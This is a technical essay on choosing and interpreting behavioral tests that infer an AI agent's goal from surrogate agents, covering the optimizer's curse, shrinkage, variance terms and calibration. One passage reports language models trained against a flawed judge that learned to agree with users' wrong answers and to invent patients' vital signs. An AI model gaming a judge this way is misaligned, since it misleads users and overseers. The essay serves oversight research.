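A penalty of 3 is almost ideal if there is no good test to find. If there is one, that penalty reduces the chance of picking it from 60% to 16%. A penalty of 2 works fairly well in both cases. When the good test is present, it hardly changes the average but cuts the chance of running a worthless test from 40% to 15%. That matters because a worthless test can produce a confident wrong verdict.

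Subtracting a fixed amount is also a crude correction for random error. If true differences and errors are normally distributed around zero, Bayes' rule instead multiplies each predicted difference by the fraction s² / (s² + σ²) from Hu and Tang's formula, where s is the standard deviation of the true differences and σ is here the standard deviation of the errors on the particular test. When s is 1, the multiplier is 0.8 if σ is 1/2, 0.5 if σ is 1 and 0.1 if σ is 3. A very large predicted difference can outweigh a fixed subtraction, but the multiplier reduces it in proportion. If the score is bounded, a fixed subtraction can instead be impossible to outweigh. Expected information gain for two goals can't exceed 1 bit, so any penalty above 1 bit works as a hard limit.

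Either form requires evidence of how surrogate error grows with unfamiliarity. A tester could collect it by running agents trained on known goals, as in the direct measurement proposed earlier. The search would select the levels from kinds that the surrogates weren't trained on. If predicted disagreement is too high by 0.1 bits at an unfamiliarity of 1 and by 0.5 bits at an unfamiliarity of 5, a λ of 0.1 is reasonable over that range. If the error doesn't grow with U, then U is a useless measure and the penalty only discards tests.

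Such evidence is limited to the kinds of unfamiliarity that the tester thought to include. Li and colleagues found with images that a measure that works for one kind can fail for another, so a weight based on new backgrounds may be wrong for new obstacles. The tester can at least repeat the search with several weights. If the same test ranks first over a wide range, the choice doesn't depend on the exact weight. If a different test ranks first as soon as λ rises above zero, the original test's lead was small compared with its unfamiliarity, and surrogate error could easily account for it.

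## Can surrogate uncertainty be made part of each goal hypothesis?

Another remedy is to include doubt about the surrogate in the goal hypothesis itself. The hypothesis "the agent wants the coin" then predicts a spread of behavior wide enough to cover the ways its surrogates could be wrong. The tester uses this spread both to choose the test and to interpret the result. A penalty for unfamiliarity affects only the choice of test, so if the search still picks a bad one, the surrogates' predictions are as overconfident as before.

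### Averaged likelihoods

When a tester has several surrogates per goal, the differences between them supply the spread. Suppose each of the M surrogates for goal g is equally likely to be the one that describes the agent. After n runs with results y_1 to y_n, the likelihood of the goal is

L_g = (1/M) Σ_m [p_gm(y_1|x_1) × … × p_gm(y_n|x_n)]

The tester multiplies the probabilities within each surrogate, then averages over the surrogates. For a single run, this is the same average the search uses to score tests.

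In a version of the earlier fork example with five surrogates per goal, all five A surrogates predict left with probability 0.95. Three of the B surrogates give left a probability of 0.05 and the other two correctly give it 0.90, so the B average is 0.39. After the agent goes left once, the odds are 0.95/0.39, or 2.4 to 1, in favor of A. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps going left, both in this case and in the earlier one with a single surrogate per goal.

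| Lefts in a row | Odds for A with one surrogate per goal | Odds with each surrogate carried through | Odds from multiplying the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 361 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 2.9 | 14 |

The first left is strong evidence against the three bad B surrogates, whose combined share of B's probability falls from 60% to 8%. The other two B surrogates predict left, so B's probability for a second left rises from 0.39 to 0.83, and a second left is little evidence about the goal. The right-hand column is wrong because it resets B's prediction to 0.39 before every run, as if a different agent took the test each time.

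Huan and colleagues describe the same choice for any unknown that affects the results but isn't what the experimenter wants to learn. Its value may stay the same across observations or be new for each one. Repeated runs of one test share a value, because the agent is the same. It is less clear whether different tests do, since a surrogate that is right at one fork may be wrong at another. If surrogate errors at three different forks were independent, the correct odds after three lefts would be 14 to 1.

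Carrying each surrogate through also stops the tester from getting stuck on the same test. After one left turn, repeating the fork is expected to yield only 0.02 bits of information, so the tester would move on to another test. If B's prediction were reset to 0.39, repeating the fork would still appear to yield 0.26 bits.

The averaged likelihood reduces the harm from this fork but doesn't remove it. By Catanach and Das's measure, which uses the agent's actual behavior, the tester now loses an average of 0.22 bits per run instead of 1.20. Much of the remaining harm comes from right turns. An agent with either goal would turn right one time in ten, but a right turn gives odds of 12 to 1 for B.

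Repeating the test enough times can also make the verdict confident again. Two of the B surrogates predict exactly 0.90, and none of the A surrogates do. If the agent goes left in 90 of 100 runs, the odds are 3 to 1 for B, and at 180 of 200 they are 25 to 1. The spread of the A surrogates' predictions does not reveal their small error because they all share it.

### Added variance

For a numerical result, such as the agent's final position, the tester can represent surrogate error as extra variance. Suppose the surrogate for goal g predicts an average position μ_g, and the agent's position varies between runs with variance σ². If the surrogate's error is independent and normal with mean zero and variance s², the hypothesis predicts

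y ~ Normal(μ_g, σ² + s²)

because the variances of independent quantities add. The average of n runs of the same test has variance s² + σ²/n, which never falls below s².

In an earlier example, the surrogates predicted positions of 2 and 5 screen widths, with a standard deviation of half a screen, and the agent stopped at 3.25. This gave odds of 20 to 1 for A, although the result fitted neither prediction. Including surrogate error with a standard deviation of one screen lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1. Ten runs averaging 3.25 would raise the odds only to 2.1 to 1, because the surrogate error is the same in every run. Treating it as new noise in each run would instead give about 400 to 1.

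Wider predictions do less to improve the choice of test. In the earlier example, the familiar test has a true disagreement of 1.0 and the 100 unfamiliar tests are worthless. Suppose the agent's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, and each surrogate's error on an unfamiliar test has a variance of 0.5, so the net error still has a variance of 1. When two predictions are normal with equal variances, the expected information gain depends only on the gap between their means divided by their standard deviation. This ratio is 2 for the familiar test. For the highest-scoring worthless test it is typically about 2.75/0.87, or 3.2, and the search still picks a worthless test more than 99.9% of the time.

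The added variance widens each prediction but leaves it centered on the surrogate's guess, and the optimizer's curse makes those guesses too far apart. The tester also has to move them closer together, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. Suppose the tester expects true differences on unfamiliar tests to be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and has no expectation about the average of the two positions. Bayes' rule then halves each predicted difference and leaves a variance of 0.625 around each prediction, including the variation between runs. The chance of picking a worthless test falls to about 15%.

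Even without this correction, the added variance makes a bad test less misleading. On a worthless test with a predicted difference of 2.75, the median result would give odds of about 190 to 1 in favor of one of the goals if the tester ignored surrogate error. With the added variance, the odds would be about 6 to 1.

### Scores that weigh disagreement by its variance

Statisticians have used prediction variance in this way since the 1960s, when Box and Hill proposed the score described earlier. The models in their field had parameters fitted to noisy data, so part of each prediction's variance came from measurement noise and part from uncertainty about the parameters. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the total variances of two predictions. For one numerical result and two equally probable hypotheses, the formula that Olofsson and colleagues give for Box and Hill's score is proportional to

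σ_A²/σ_B² + σ_B²/σ_A² − 2 + (μ_A − μ_B)² (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_B²)

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed a different score in 1983:

[2σ² + (μ_A − μ_B)²] / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ² is the noise variance alone. In both scores, a given difference counts for less when the predictions are uncertain, but only Box and Hill's rewards a difference between the variances themselves.

That matters when one goal has much worse surrogates than the other. Suppose both goals predict that the agent will stop at 4 screens, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 5 for B. Box and Hill's formula scores this test 98, and scores a test where the predictions are three screens apart and both have a standard deviation of 0.5 at 72. The formula of Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti scores them 0.02 and 19, respectively, which reverses the ranking.

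The unequal variances also affect how to interpret the test result. If the agent stops at exactly 4 screens, Bayes' rule gives odds of 10 to 1 for A, merely because B's prediction was vague. If it stops at 6, the odds are about 275 to 1 for B, because A's prediction was too narrow. Neither result is good evidence about the goal if the variances reflect only how well the tester trained the surrogates. Using the same added variance for both goals would avoid this problem, but it would treat the better surrogate as less reliable than it is.

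Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti also noticed that Box and Hill's procedure can give different probabilities when the same results arrive in a different order. The averaged likelihood doesn't have this defect, because the probabilities that each surrogate gives the results have the same product in any order.

### Surrogates for rival chemical models

The variance can also include a surrogate's own error. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, wanted to handle rival models that exist only as complicated computer code, for which the classical formulas are hard to apply. They ran each model at many settings and replaced it with a surrogate fitted to the outputs. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that supplies a variance with each prediction. This variance is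 usually small near the points used to fit the curve and larger away from them. They added it to the variance from the uncertain parameters and the measurement noise.

They compared this method with the classical one, which works directly from the models' equations, on four models of a chemical reaction. Each model had four unknown parameters and predicted two measured quantities from two settings. One of the models generated the data. Each of 500 simulated cases began with five random measurements, and the program could then choose up to 40 more. The table gives results for three rules for deciding between the models, each paired with its usual score for choosing experiments. Akaike weights compare models by how well they fit, with a penalty for the number of parameters.

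| Rule for the verdict | Source of predictions | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Average extra experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability (Box and Hill) | Equations | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 2.60 |
| Posterior probability (Box and Hill) | Surrogates | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0% | 4.31 |
| Akaike weights | Equations | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 2.08 |
| Akaike weights | Surrogates | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% | 2.72 |
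| Chi-squared test | Equations | 64.2% | 5.0% | 30.8% | 2.87 |
| Chi-squared test | Surrogates | 47.4% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 2.23 |

With the first two rules, the surrogates gave far fewer wrong verdicts but needed more experiments. With the chi-squared test, which can reject every model, they mainly produced more inconclusive cases. In their later paper on the GPdoemd software, Olofsson and colleagues suggest that the surrogates' added variance may explain this caution.

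The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy. The classical method used the exact equations, so its wrong verdicts must have had a cause other than surrogate error, such as its rough approximation of parameter uncertainty. The surrogates' extra variance may only have compensated for that. Running the same inaccurate surrogates with and without the variance term would isolate the effect. The averages in the last column also cover only the cases that ended with the right verdict, so each row averages over a different set of cases.

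The pattern didn't hold in the other problems. On ammonia synthesis, Box and Hill's procedure reached no wrong verdicts with either method, and one version of the surrogates was less cautious, needing 6.31 extra experiments instead of 20.85. In the hardest form of the fluid-mixing problem, the same surrogates did much worse than the equations.

Olofsson and colleagues also had an advantage over a goal tester because they could run the original models at any setting. They note that using the original model's prediction instead of the surrogate's would make the extra variance unnecessary.

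### A separate term for surrogate error

An ensemble or a Gaussian process shows only the doubt that its own construction reveals. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), proposed a method that also tries to correct for errors that remain even when a model's parameters fit the data as well as possible. They illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of slides on the method, writes each observation as the model's prediction plus a discrepancy plus noise, and *Inverting Imperfect Model* reports that including the discrepancy gives quite different conclusions about the model's parameters. For goal tests, the equation would be

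y = μ_g(x) + δ_g(x) + ε

where ε is the variation between runs and δ_g(x) is the surrogate's error on test x. The method treats the discrepancy as a Gaussian process with mean zero, so similar tests have similar errors. An error that the tester discovers on one level then changes the predictions for levels like it.

*Bayesian experimental design* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between experiments that inform estimates of the physical quantities of interest and experiments that train a neural network to correct the model. Each improvement helps with the next step. A goal tester could likewise alternate between tests of the goal and tests that improve the surrogates.

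This would work for errors shared by both goals' surrogates. Both goals predict the same behavior on ordinary levels, so if the agent always stops half a screen short of the prediction there, the tester can correct both surrogates without knowing the goal. Errors specific to one goal's surrogate are harder to correct, because if the agent stops three screens from where the B surrogate predicted, it may have goal A, or it may have goal B and the surrogate may be wrong.

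How far a single test can distinguish these explanations depends on how large an error the tester allows for. Suppose the predictions are a distance D apart and the discrepancy for each goal has a standard deviation of s. If the agent always stops exactly where A predicts, repeating the test brings the odds for A no higher than

exp(D² / 2s²)

For predictions three screens apart, this ceiling is 90 to 1 when s is one screen, 3.1 to 1 when s is two, and 1.6 to 1 when s is three. To exceed it, the tester needs different tests whose discrepancies are at least partly independent. With s at two screens, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take five such tests, even if the agent stopped exactly where A predicted on every one.

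### Rejecting every hypothesis

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so Buzzi-Ferraris and his colleagues used a chi-squared test, which checks each hypothesis against the data separately. The test divides each prediction error by its expected standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the tester rejects the hypothesis, and may reject every hypothesis this way.

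Suppose the agent in the earlier example stops at 3.25 screens twice. Without added variance, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 400 to 1 for A. But errors this large would occur only about twice in 1,000 pairs of runs under A, and far less often under B, so a tester using Olofsson and colleagues' 1% threshold would reject both hypotheses. The surrogates could be wrong, or the agent's actual goal could be missing from the list, and the test of fit can't distinguish these possibilities.

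A test of fit does not protect against error when a wrong hypothesis happens to fit well. At the fork, an agent with goal B usually goes left, as the A surrogate predicts. If a single B surrogate gives left a probability of 0.05, two lefts in a row have a probability of 0.0025 under B, so the tester would reject B, the agent's actual goal, and keep A. With the ensemble, two lefts have a probability of 0.33 under B, so the tester would keep both goals.

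Olofsson and colleagues likewise describe the chi-squared procedure as less prone to picking the least inaccurate model, but not immune to it. In their chemical example with the original equations, 30.8% of cases ended inconclusively when experiments were chosen for disagreement, compared with 9.8% when they were chosen at random. Random selection found the right model more often, in 85.8% of cases instead of 64.2%, but took an average of 10.39 extra experiments instead of 2.87. The inconclusive cases include those where the test rejected every model and those that reached the limit on experiments, so the difference doesn't show how often the search for disagreement led the tester to reject the right model.

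### Generalized Bayesian design

Some researchers change the updating rule instead of widening the predictions. In generalized Bayesian inference, which Barlas and colleagues extend to the choice of experiments, a loss function ℓ measures how badly a hypothesis fits a result. The updated probability of a goal is proportional to

p(g) exp(−ω ℓ_g(x, y))

The learning rate ω controls how strongly the data count. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case where ω is 1 and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Keeping that loss but setting ω below 1 raises the likelihood to a power below 1, which is the precaution Jewson describes. Other losses give less weight to a result the further it lies from the model's prediction.

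Barlas and colleagues use the same loss to choose experiments. Like the ordinary score, their Gibbs expected information gain averages the change in beliefs over possible results, but it gives less weight to results that the loss treats as suspect. They tested it on four simulated problems with two kinds of wrong model, one that did not account for corrupted measurements and one that assumed the wrong noise.

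The benefits depended on the problem. In a drug study with five measurements, where a measurement had a 50% chance of being an outlier, a loss that discounts outliers often gave the most accurate predictions under both kinds of wrong model. When the model was right, it did worse than ordinary Bayesian design because it learned more slowly. With the simpler power likelihood, predictions under the wrong models got worse with more data, probably because the learning rate was unsuitable. In the search for two hidden objects described earlier, the new method did better when there were outliers. When the assumed noise was only slightly wrong, ordinary design also worked well. Comparisons with ordinary scores and random choice showed that the new score gave a benefit beyond that of the more cautious updating.

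Like Sloman and colleagues' experiments, these measured only the accuracy of predictions. The errors in them were also mostly of a kind that more data can expose, since a corrupted measurement stands out from sound ones. A surrogate's error at a fork is the same in every run, so no result stands out. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value used in the drug study, the odds after three lefts would be about 6 to 1 instead of 6,859 to 1, but nine lefts in ten runs would still give odds of 111 to 1 for A. For mirror-image predictions, a lower learning rate also leaves the ranking of tests unchanged, so the search would still choose the most confident pair of surrogates.

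*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) describes a different way to choose experiments. The experimenter predicts the results with a separate "designer distribution", which should be closer to reality than the model used for the analysis but doesn't have to answer the experimenter's question. For example, an experimenter who plans to fit a smooth curve could choose the measurements with a model that allows a different average at every setting. A goal tester could predict behavior from a broad collection of agents with many training histories, including agents whose goals are unclear. That would give a more realistic range of behavior on a strange level, but the tester would still need predictions for each goal to interpret the result.

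### Paying for the added doubt

Wider predictions make each test less informative. Suppose two goals predict positions one screen apart, and the agent's position has a standard deviation of half a screen. If the predictions are right, it takes about three tests on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. Surrogate error with a standard deviation of one screen raises this to about 12, even if the errors are independent across tests.

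More cases will also remain undecided. Olofsson and colleagues included a biochemical problem in which two of the four models made almost the same predictions. With Box and Hill's procedure, 76.2% of cases were inconclusive after up to 100 extra experiments, 15.9% ended with the right model and 7.9% with a wrong one. Removing the near-duplicate of the right model raised the success rate to 89.5%. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" could be equally hard to separate once each has a wide spread. An undecided case is better than a wrong verdict if the tester can keep testing, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide now whether to use the agent.

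Adding variance to a hypothesis also makes it harder to refute. With an added standard deviation of one screen, a stop at 3.25 screens is no longer surprising under either goal, since an error at least that large would occur 26% of the time under A and 12% under B. Even after a second stop in the same place, the chi-squared test would reject neither goal if it allowed for the error that the two runs share. The variance added to prevent a false verdict can therefore also hide evidence that the surrogates are bad.

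All these methods require the tester to decide how much doubt to add, usually with little relevant data. Errors on ordinary levels are a poor guide, and the spread of an ensemble leaves out errors its members share. The discussion of model discrepancy in the mogp-emulator software guide recommends expert judgment when there are too few observations to estimate the discrepancy accurately. The learning rate in generalized Bayesian methods is hard to set for the same reason. Barlas and colleagues note that very few methods exist for setting it before any data arrive, and they chose different rates for their problems based partly on what they knew about the errors they had introduced. Huan and colleagues call adding terms to a model "at best a partial solution", since the modeler must be able to build a better model.

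A tester who can't estimate the surrogate error can still calculate how large it would have to be to undermine the verdict. For the single stop at 3.25 screens, the odds for A fall from 20:1 to below 3:1 once the surrogate error's standard deviation exceeds about two-thirds of a screen. If errors of that size are plausible on such a level, the result is weak evidence for A.

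## Can a shortlisted test be checked before it is run?

A search may cover a hundred thousand levels, which leaves little computation for each. Once it has produced a shortlist of a few dozen, the tester can examine each one closely before running any of them on the agent under test. The available checks range from a line of arithmetic to training a new set of agents.

None of these checks can recover a good test that the search left off the shortlist. The earlier example had one familiar test with a true disagreement of 1.0 and 100 worthless unfamiliar tests. About 32 of the worthless tests score above 1.0, so a shortlist of ten would almost certainly leave out the familiar test, while a shortlist of 40 would include it about 95% of the time.

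### Shrinking the predicted disagreement

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which shrinks each estimate before ranking the options, needs no new surrogates. If true differences are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation t, and net surrogate errors with standard deviation s, the tester multiplies each predicted difference by the same kind of fraction as before:

t² / (t² + s²)

This takes so little computation that the tester can apply it to the whole pool before drawing up the shortlist. If t and s are right, it also removes the optimizer's curse, however many tests the search considered. The proof of the curse holds the true values fixed and averages over the errors. But the tester knows only the estimates, so Bayes' rule averages over the true values given those estimates.

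The table applies the formula to a familiar test and an unfamiliar one, with different assumptions about the unfamiliar one.

| Test | t | s | Predicted difference | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.75 | 1.90 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.85 |

If the spread of true differences, t, is the same for both kinds of test, shrinkage reverses the order and the familiar test ranks first. But t may well be larger for unfamiliar tests, since the goals differ mainly on those. If t is 1.5 for the unfamiliar test, that test ranks first again.

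The tester can't tell from the scores alone which test to choose. Predicted differences have a variance of t² + s², which is 3.25 in both of the last two rows, so the common statistical method of estimating t from their spread won't work here. The two pools of tests would look the same, even though the unfamiliar test is the better choice in one and the familiar test in the other. To separate t from s, the tester has to know how wrong the surrogates are on unfamiliar levels.

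A modest mistake about t can undo the correction. In the example with 100 worthless tests, a tester who assumes that t is 0.5 on unfamiliar levels picks the familiar test more than 99.9% of the time. This falls to 47% if the tester assumes 0.75, and to 0.4% if the tester assumes 1.0. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the more general complaint that it isn't obvious which prior to use. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which is about randomized experiments, warns that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the results have been selected. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

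The fixed multiplier also assumes that errors are normally distributed. If errors are heavy-tailed, Bayes' rule shrinks a very large predicted difference by a larger fraction than a moderate one, because a single extreme error is the more likely explanation for the very large one.

### Scoring the shortlist with fresh surrogates

Another check is to rescore the shortlist with surrogates that the search did not use. The search favored tests on which its own surrogates happened to err, but it could not select for the new surrogates' independent errors.

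The tester should record the direction of the predicted difference. Suppose the search predicted that an agent with goal A would stop 2.75 screens to the right of an agent with goal B, when both would really stop in the same place. A fresh pair of surrogates with independent errors would predict no difference on average. If the tester ignored the direction, the fresh score would average 0.80.

This check can miss errors that the fresh surrogates share with the old ones. If the net errors of different pairs have a correlation of 0.3, the fresh pair's prediction averages 0.83 screens in the same direction, and with a correlation of 0.9 it averages 2.5. The fresh surrogates should therefore differ from the old ones in more than their random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that ensembles worked better with varied pretraining.

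Choosing the test with the highest fresh score also reintroduces the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. Suppose the shortlist contains the familiar test and 39 worthless ones, and the fresh errors are independent. With one fresh pair, the familiar test scores highest only about 0.1% of the time. Averaging eight fresh pairs raises this to 91%.

Training eight fresh pairs, or 16 more surrogates, would take 640 hours of GPU time at the rate Ramanauskas and Şimşek reported. Running them on 40 levels adds little to that. They stop being fresh once the tester uses their scores to guide another search, so each new round of searching needs a new set.

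### Retraining surrogates on the shortlisted levels

If a "get the coin" surrogate runs in circles on a shortlisted level, it may only need practice. The tester can train both surrogates further on that level and variations of it, each with its own reward, and see whether they still disagree. If the disagreement disappears, lack of practice probably caused it. If it remains, the two goals require different behavior there, at least from an agent that has practiced. The agent under test has not practiced, so it may still be unable to act on the difference.

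Engineers refine surrogates in this way while they choose experiments. *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design* (DeGennaro and Alexander, 2020) describes a program that runs experiments to learn an unknown quantity and then has to choose the best action. Its surrogate estimates the loss from each action for each possible value of the unknown. In the paper's main example, the best action lay in a small, isolated dip in the loss that a coarse surrogate could easily miss. One version of the program fitted its surrogate to 48 exact calculations. Another started with 32. Once the experiments had narrowed the range of the unknown, it could add up to 16 more near the calculation in that range that most affected the surrogate.

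After about 100 experiments, the refined surrogate began to lead to better actions than the fixed one, although it never used more calculations. Calculating all 4,096 costs exactly was better still, and needed roughly a tenth as many experiments to reach the accuracy the refined surrogate reached after 256. DeGennaro and Alexander therefore recommend surrogates only when computation is more expensive than experiments.

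That trade-off doesn't carry over to goal testing. In their examples, the program had the exact probability of each experimental result for each value of the unknown, so extra experiments could make up for a poor surrogate. A goal tester also uses surrogates to interpret the results, so running more tests can add more misleading evidence. *Sequential Bayesian Design for Efficient Surrogate Construction* (2025) describes a method that also interprets the data with its surrogate, and rebuilds the surrogate at each step from points in the region that currently looks most probable. But like DeGennaro and Alexander's program, this method can run the exact model at those points, whereas a goal tester who trains a surrogate further only gets another imperfect agent.

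Retraining can help even without new data. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020), Fannjiang and Listgarten retrained a predictor as a search moved through possible designs, giving each existing data point a weight w equal to

w(x) = p_search(x) / p_training(x)

where p_search is how often the search currently proposes x and p_training is how often x occurs in the training data. The predictor thus becomes more accurate where the search is looking, at the expense of other regions.

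They tried this with six search methods for designing superconductors, treating a model fitted to 21,263 known materials as the truth. The median true critical temperature of the materials with the highest predicted values rose by 8 to 33 kelvin, depending on the method. The predictor's error on these materials fell with five of the methods but rose from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin with the sixth, although that method's designs still improved.

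Reweighting concentrates the weight on fewer data points. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², so if ten of 1,000 training levels get 100 times the weight of the others, the predictor learns from the equivalent of about 39 levels. A tester who can generate levels can avoid this by making more of the shortlisted kind. Reweighting can't help if the training data contain nothing like the shortlisted levels. Fannjiang and Listgarten also had no way to estimate how far the retrained predictor remained from the truth, so a tester may reduce the error by retraining without knowing how much is left.

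### Running agents with known goals

A tester can measure the remaining error by training agents to have each goal and running them on the shortlisted tests. This checks the surrogate for every goal, whereas running the agent under test can check only one. At the fork, for example, the surrogates predict that an agent with goal B will almost always go right. If five agents trained to have goal B all go left, the tester should drop the test. If all five go right, the prediction has fair evidence behind it, because agents that went left half the time would produce that result only 3% of the time.

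An agent with a known goal is useful for this check only if it resembles the agent under test, but training it to have a known goal makes it less similar. To make sure that a CoinRun agent pursues the coin, for example, the tester has to put coins in varied places during training, which the agent under test never experienced. Training may also fail to instill the goal fully, as Højmark and colleagues suspected of one of their models. The tester then needs separate evidence of what the "known" goals are.

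Training agents for every shortlist would take a lot of computation. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, describe a way to reuse one set of measurements. They study programs that use predictions to design proteins and other molecules, and they correct the predictions with labeled examples, meaning designs whose true properties are known. For goal tests, the labeled examples would be calibration levels on which the tester has already run agents with known goals. The corrected average difference for N selected tests is

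(1/N) Σ_i D(x_i) + (1/n) Σ_j w(x_j) [T(x_j) − D(x_j)]

The first sum covers the selected tests and the second covers n calibration levels. D is the predicted difference, T is the difference that the agents with known goals showed in the predicted direction, and w is how much more common a level is among the selected tests than among the calibration levels.

Suppose 90% of the selected tests have strange backgrounds, compared with half of the calibration levels. The weights are then 1.8 for strange backgrounds and 0.2 for ordinary ones. If the surrogates overstate the difference by 1.5 screens on strange backgrounds and 0.1 on ordinary ones, the weighted correction is −1.36 screens, which lowers a predicted average of 2.0 to 0.64. Without the weights, the corrected average would be 1.2.

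The method has several conditions, and goal testing strains all of them:

- The weights must be right. In the example, they depend only on the background, but a search also picks the levels with the largest errors among those with strange backgrounds. The weights have to reflect that selection too, which requires knowing how likely the search is to produce each level.
- The labeled examples must be independent of the predictor's training data. Running two agents on 5,000 levels doesn't give 5,000 independent measurements, because each agent's quirks affect all its results.
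- The same design must have the same distribution of labels in both sets. Physics ensures this for a protein, but the agent under test may not behave like the agents used for calibration.

Fannjiang and Park use the correction to choose among settings of a design program, and require stronger evidence when they compare more settings. In one experiment, they chose among 101 settings that determined how far new proteins could depart from the training data, a choice similar to a tester's when setting the penalty on unfamiliar tests. They wanted at most a 10% chance of selecting any setting whose proteins fell short of a target on average. Selecting by predictions alone did this 100% of the time for most targets. The corrected method did it less than 10% of the time for every target, even though it used half of the 10,000 labels for the correction instead of for training.

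In a second experiment, on RNA molecules, the researchers had to estimate the weights with a classifier. The error rate then exceeded 10% for the more ambitious targets, although the settings the method wrongly selected missed those targets only slightly. When the new designs are too unlike the labeled ones, a few labeled examples carry nearly all the weight, and the method may select nothing. The researchers consider an empty selection desirable in this case because it indicates that there isn't enough evidence.

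The guarantee covers the whole collection of designs that a setting produces, so it can't establish that any single test is good, even the one at the top of the list. It would suit a tester who plans to run 50 tests and needs most of them to be informative.

### Including tests that the search ranks lower

A tester who can run only a few calibration levels has to decide which ones to use. Ordinary levels seldom reveal the errors that matter, and the tests at the top of the shortlist may all reveal the same one. If strange backgrounds cause the largest error, for example, every top test may have a strange background. After the tester corrects that error, the search will select tests with the next largest error, such as one caused by a new obstacle.

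Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze this problem for language models trained to please an automated judge. Before the training, an expert labels a small number of outputs, and the researchers use the labels to correct the judge. Their method, envelope sampling, chooses outputs for labeling that training might favor after the correction. For each output, it takes the highest probability that a trained model could give it under any reward close to the judge's, then scales these values so that they add up to 1. If "close" means within M of the judge's score on every output, the value before scaling is

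p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−2βM))

where p is the output's probability under a model trained against the uncorrected judge, and β is the strength of the training. If e^(2βM) is 20, an output with a probability of 0.001 gets about 20 times as much weight and one with a probability of 0.5 about twice as much. The sample therefore still comes from where optimization leads, but with more of the outputs that the optimized model produces rarely.

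They tested a related version in two tasks. In one, a language model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. In the other, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and the judge rewarded completeness, even when the model had invented the patient's vital signs. Another language model stood in for the medical expert. The table shows the results after training against the corrected judge.

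| Source of the labeled outputs | Wrong trivia answers, after 256 labels | Notes with severe fabrication, out of 192, after 8 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 33.5% | 29 |
| Model trained against the uncorrected judge | 4.8% | 1 |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% | 4 |

In the trivia task, training against the uncorrected judge gave 37.7% wrong answers, and labeling typical outputs hardly helped. Labeling the most optimized outputs worked about as well as envelope sampling in the clinical task and nearly as well in the trivia task. Dandapanthula and colleagues think this is because the judge overrated all the bad outputs to a similar degree.

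They also simulated a judge that overrated four bad outputs by 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 points. Labeling the optimized model's outputs corrected only the largest error, and the final model was almost as bad as with no labels. Labeling an even mix of typical and optimized outputs had the same problem. With 64 labels, envelope sampling removed nearly all of the harm.

For goal testing, this is a reason to run agents with known goals on lower-scoring tests as well as the highest-scoring ones, and to include unusual levels among the lower-scoring tests. A tester could group high-scoring levels by what is unusual about them, then calibrate on some levels from every group, including the lower-ranked ones. The exact formula is harder to transfer because it requires the probability of each candidate, which a search that only ranks levels doesn't supply. The theory also concerns the quality of a trained model,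 not how well a test separates two goals.

The method also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption usually can't be verified. A tester using the method would need a similar limit on surrogate error, and would have to choose that limit before measuring the errors on the levels that matter.
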